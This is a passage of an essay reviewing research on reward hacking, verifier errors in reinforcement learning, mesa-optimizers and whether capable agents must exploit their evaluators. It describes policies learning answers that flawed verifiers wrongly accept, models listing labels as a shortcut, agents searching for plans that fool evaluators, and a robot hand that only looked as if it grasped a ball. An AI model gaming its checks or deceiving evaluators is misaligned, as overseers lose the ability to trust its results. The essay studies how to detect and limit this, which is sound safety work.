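*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) constructed a more extreme case. A small language model had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

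Their analysis explains how accepted errors can take over. Two effects change the ratio of accepted errors to right answers. Reinforcing accepted answers also reinforces the errors among them, which raises the ratio, and does so more strongly the larger the errors' share already is. Learning to give right answers can also make accepted errors more or less likely. In a simple simulation, correctness kept improving when errors started at 10% of accepted answers, rose and then fell when they started at 30%, and fell from the beginning when they started at 50%.

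Moya and colleagues also prove that no monitor can detect the problem from the training record alone, however much data it has. The prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients would be the same if every accepted answer were right.

Mahmoud and colleagues nevertheless found a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric available, then measured how much less probable the same answers were without it. The difference shrank as the policy learned the rubric's criteria. In all four runs, the difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's ratings, whereas the verifier's reward peaked at or near the end of the run. This is compatible with the proof because the rubric's text contains information about correctness that the verdicts lack.

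### When the network does the searching

In all these systems, developers can count the training steps or the candidates. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) describes a network that training has turned into an optimizer, called a mesa-optimizer. It searches internally for outputs that do well on its own objective, which can differ from the one its developers used in training. Training also determines when the internal search stops.

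Nobody can directly set the budget of such a search from outside the network. A developer can limit the number of layers or the length of the written reasoning, but a newer network may search much more efficiently within the same limit.

A larger reasoning budget can also make shortcuts more common. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to infer a general rule from labelled examples. Some listed the labels instead, and the verifier accepted this. They did so more often on harder tasks and when they had more computation at test time. In a controlled training experiment, the shortcut appeared with this verifier but not with a stricter one. These results don't require a mesa-optimizer, since a model could learn the shortcut as a habit without any internal search.

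Chen and colleagues' puzzle solver is a small example in which we can see both the learned objective and the stopping rule. During training, they average the relative change in the solver's internal state over the last few steps of a run. Calling this average r, they compute a convergence score

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(δ − r)/κ))

where δ and κ are positive constants. The score is high if the state has almost stopped changing. Training pushes it towards 1 when the answer is right and towards 0 when the answer is wrong. At test time, the search stops once the norm, or size, of the energy's gradient falls below a threshold τ, such as 0.2.

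Stopping is correlated with correctness in this solver because training linked the two. A small gradient by itself is not evidence that an answer is right. For example, the energy E = (y² − 1)² has the gradient 4y(y² − 1), which is zero at y = −1, 0 and 1. If only y = 1 is right, a search that starts at y = −0.5 still stops at y = −1, where the gradient is also zero.

The effect of the threshold τ also depends partly on the learned scale of the energy. At y = 0.5, the gradient of this energy is −1.5, so a search with τ = 0.2 continues. If a network had learned the same energy at a hundredth of the scale, the gradient would be −0.015 and the search would stop immediately. Chen and colleagues train with a limited range of step sizes, which should keep the scale under control on familiar puzzles but does not guarantee this on unfamiliar ones.

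Another version learns its updates directly instead of following an energy. It solved 60% of the puzzles in one attempt, while the comparable energy-based version solved 99%. Developers can still see when this version stops changing, but they have no energy for comparing two resting points. A mesa-optimizer inside a large network would be even harder to monitor, because developers might not know which internal quantities represent the candidate answer or its score.

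### Does a capable agent have to maximize a score?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes becomes dangerous when the agent pursuing it is capable enough. The paper compares an agent that knows its environment and maximizes a learned proxy with one that knows nothing about its environment or its designer's preferences, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The untrained robot is useless but does little damage. Under the paper's conditions, the capable agent does much worse unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences.

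Marklund and colleagues measure, in bits, how much information a proxy contains about the designer's preferences. The proxy can't contain more of this information than the data used to specify it, such as a set of human choices. They also show that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. Their model therefore has a safe budget, but a better optimizer doesn't enlarge it. The argument doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating people.

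In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that capable agents could pursue their values without searching for the plan that an evaluator scores highest. An agent built to do that search has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator, and Turner doubts that anyone can build an evaluator that no plan can fool. Turner blames this problem on the agent's design. For example, a parent who cares about a child usually compares a few sensible plans instead of searching all conceivable plans for the one that seems best, and would consider it bad to be deceived about how the child is doing.

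Some systems already work without finding the lowest energy, such as translation systems that use beam search and image models that use short sampling runs. Their learned function only has to guide the search reliably among the answers the search reaches.

The best reply is that training also selects for high scores. In the work of Mahmoud and colleagues and of Moya and colleagues, reinforcement learning made the policies likely to produce answers that the verifier wrongly accepted, even though the policies did not search for the highest-scoring answer when they responded to a prompt. Removing the search at test time doesn't help if training has already done the same optimization.

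Turner can answer that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior the policy already tries. The simulation by Moya and colleagues partly supports this, since correctness kept improving when accepted errors were rare at the start. But in their language-model experiment, such errors were common from the start and became dominant. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how often capable models try such shortcuts early in training.

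Developers also have an incentive to add search, because extra descent and extra attempts made Chen and colleagues' solver more accurate. Even an agent with good values has to compare plans by its own learned judgment. If it considers enough plans, it will tend to choose one it has misjudged, unless it can recognize the mistake.

We think Turner is right that capability alone doesn't force an agent to exploit its evaluator. But an agent avoids exploiting it by considering fewer plans or staying close to familiar ones, both of which limit optimization pressure. Turner's argument is therefore a reason to build agents that need less optimization pressure, though it doesn't show that a learned energy is safe to minimize without limit.

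### Can retraining keep coverage ahead of search?

Gao and colleagues' formula for repeated retraining predicts that k rounds, each with a new reward model, raise the gain at distance d by b·d·ln k. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that the benefit diminishes with each round. This is true if the total distance stays the same, since the second round then adds 0.69·b·d and the eleventh only 0.10·b·d. But if the policy moves further as the number of rounds grows, the best gain is

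b·k·exp(a/b − 1)

which is proportional to k. Every round then adds the same amount, provided that a and b stay constant. Gao and colleagues left testing this to future work.

The ratio N/M is less reassuring if checking answers is expensive. Suppose developers start with ten checked answers for every answer drawn in use. If the number drawn doubles every year while the number checked grows by 50%, the highest risk from a single false minimum rises from 3.5% to 13% in five years.

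Where a computer can check the answers, as with Sudoku, developers can test everything the search returns and add every failure to the training data, so the data's coverage has a good chance of keeping up with the search. Where people must check the answers, they can audit a share of them. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues used audits to make known errors less likely while keeping the total acceptance rate on target, so the probability taken from those errors went to correct answers. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. The model was small, the task was artificial, and the audits were always correct.

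Human audits can be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Their own experiments couldn't include this error, because the gold model's score was correct by definition. If more capable systems produce wrong answers that people can't recognize, auditors will approve some of them, and retraining on those labels will lower the energy of answers whose energy it should raise.
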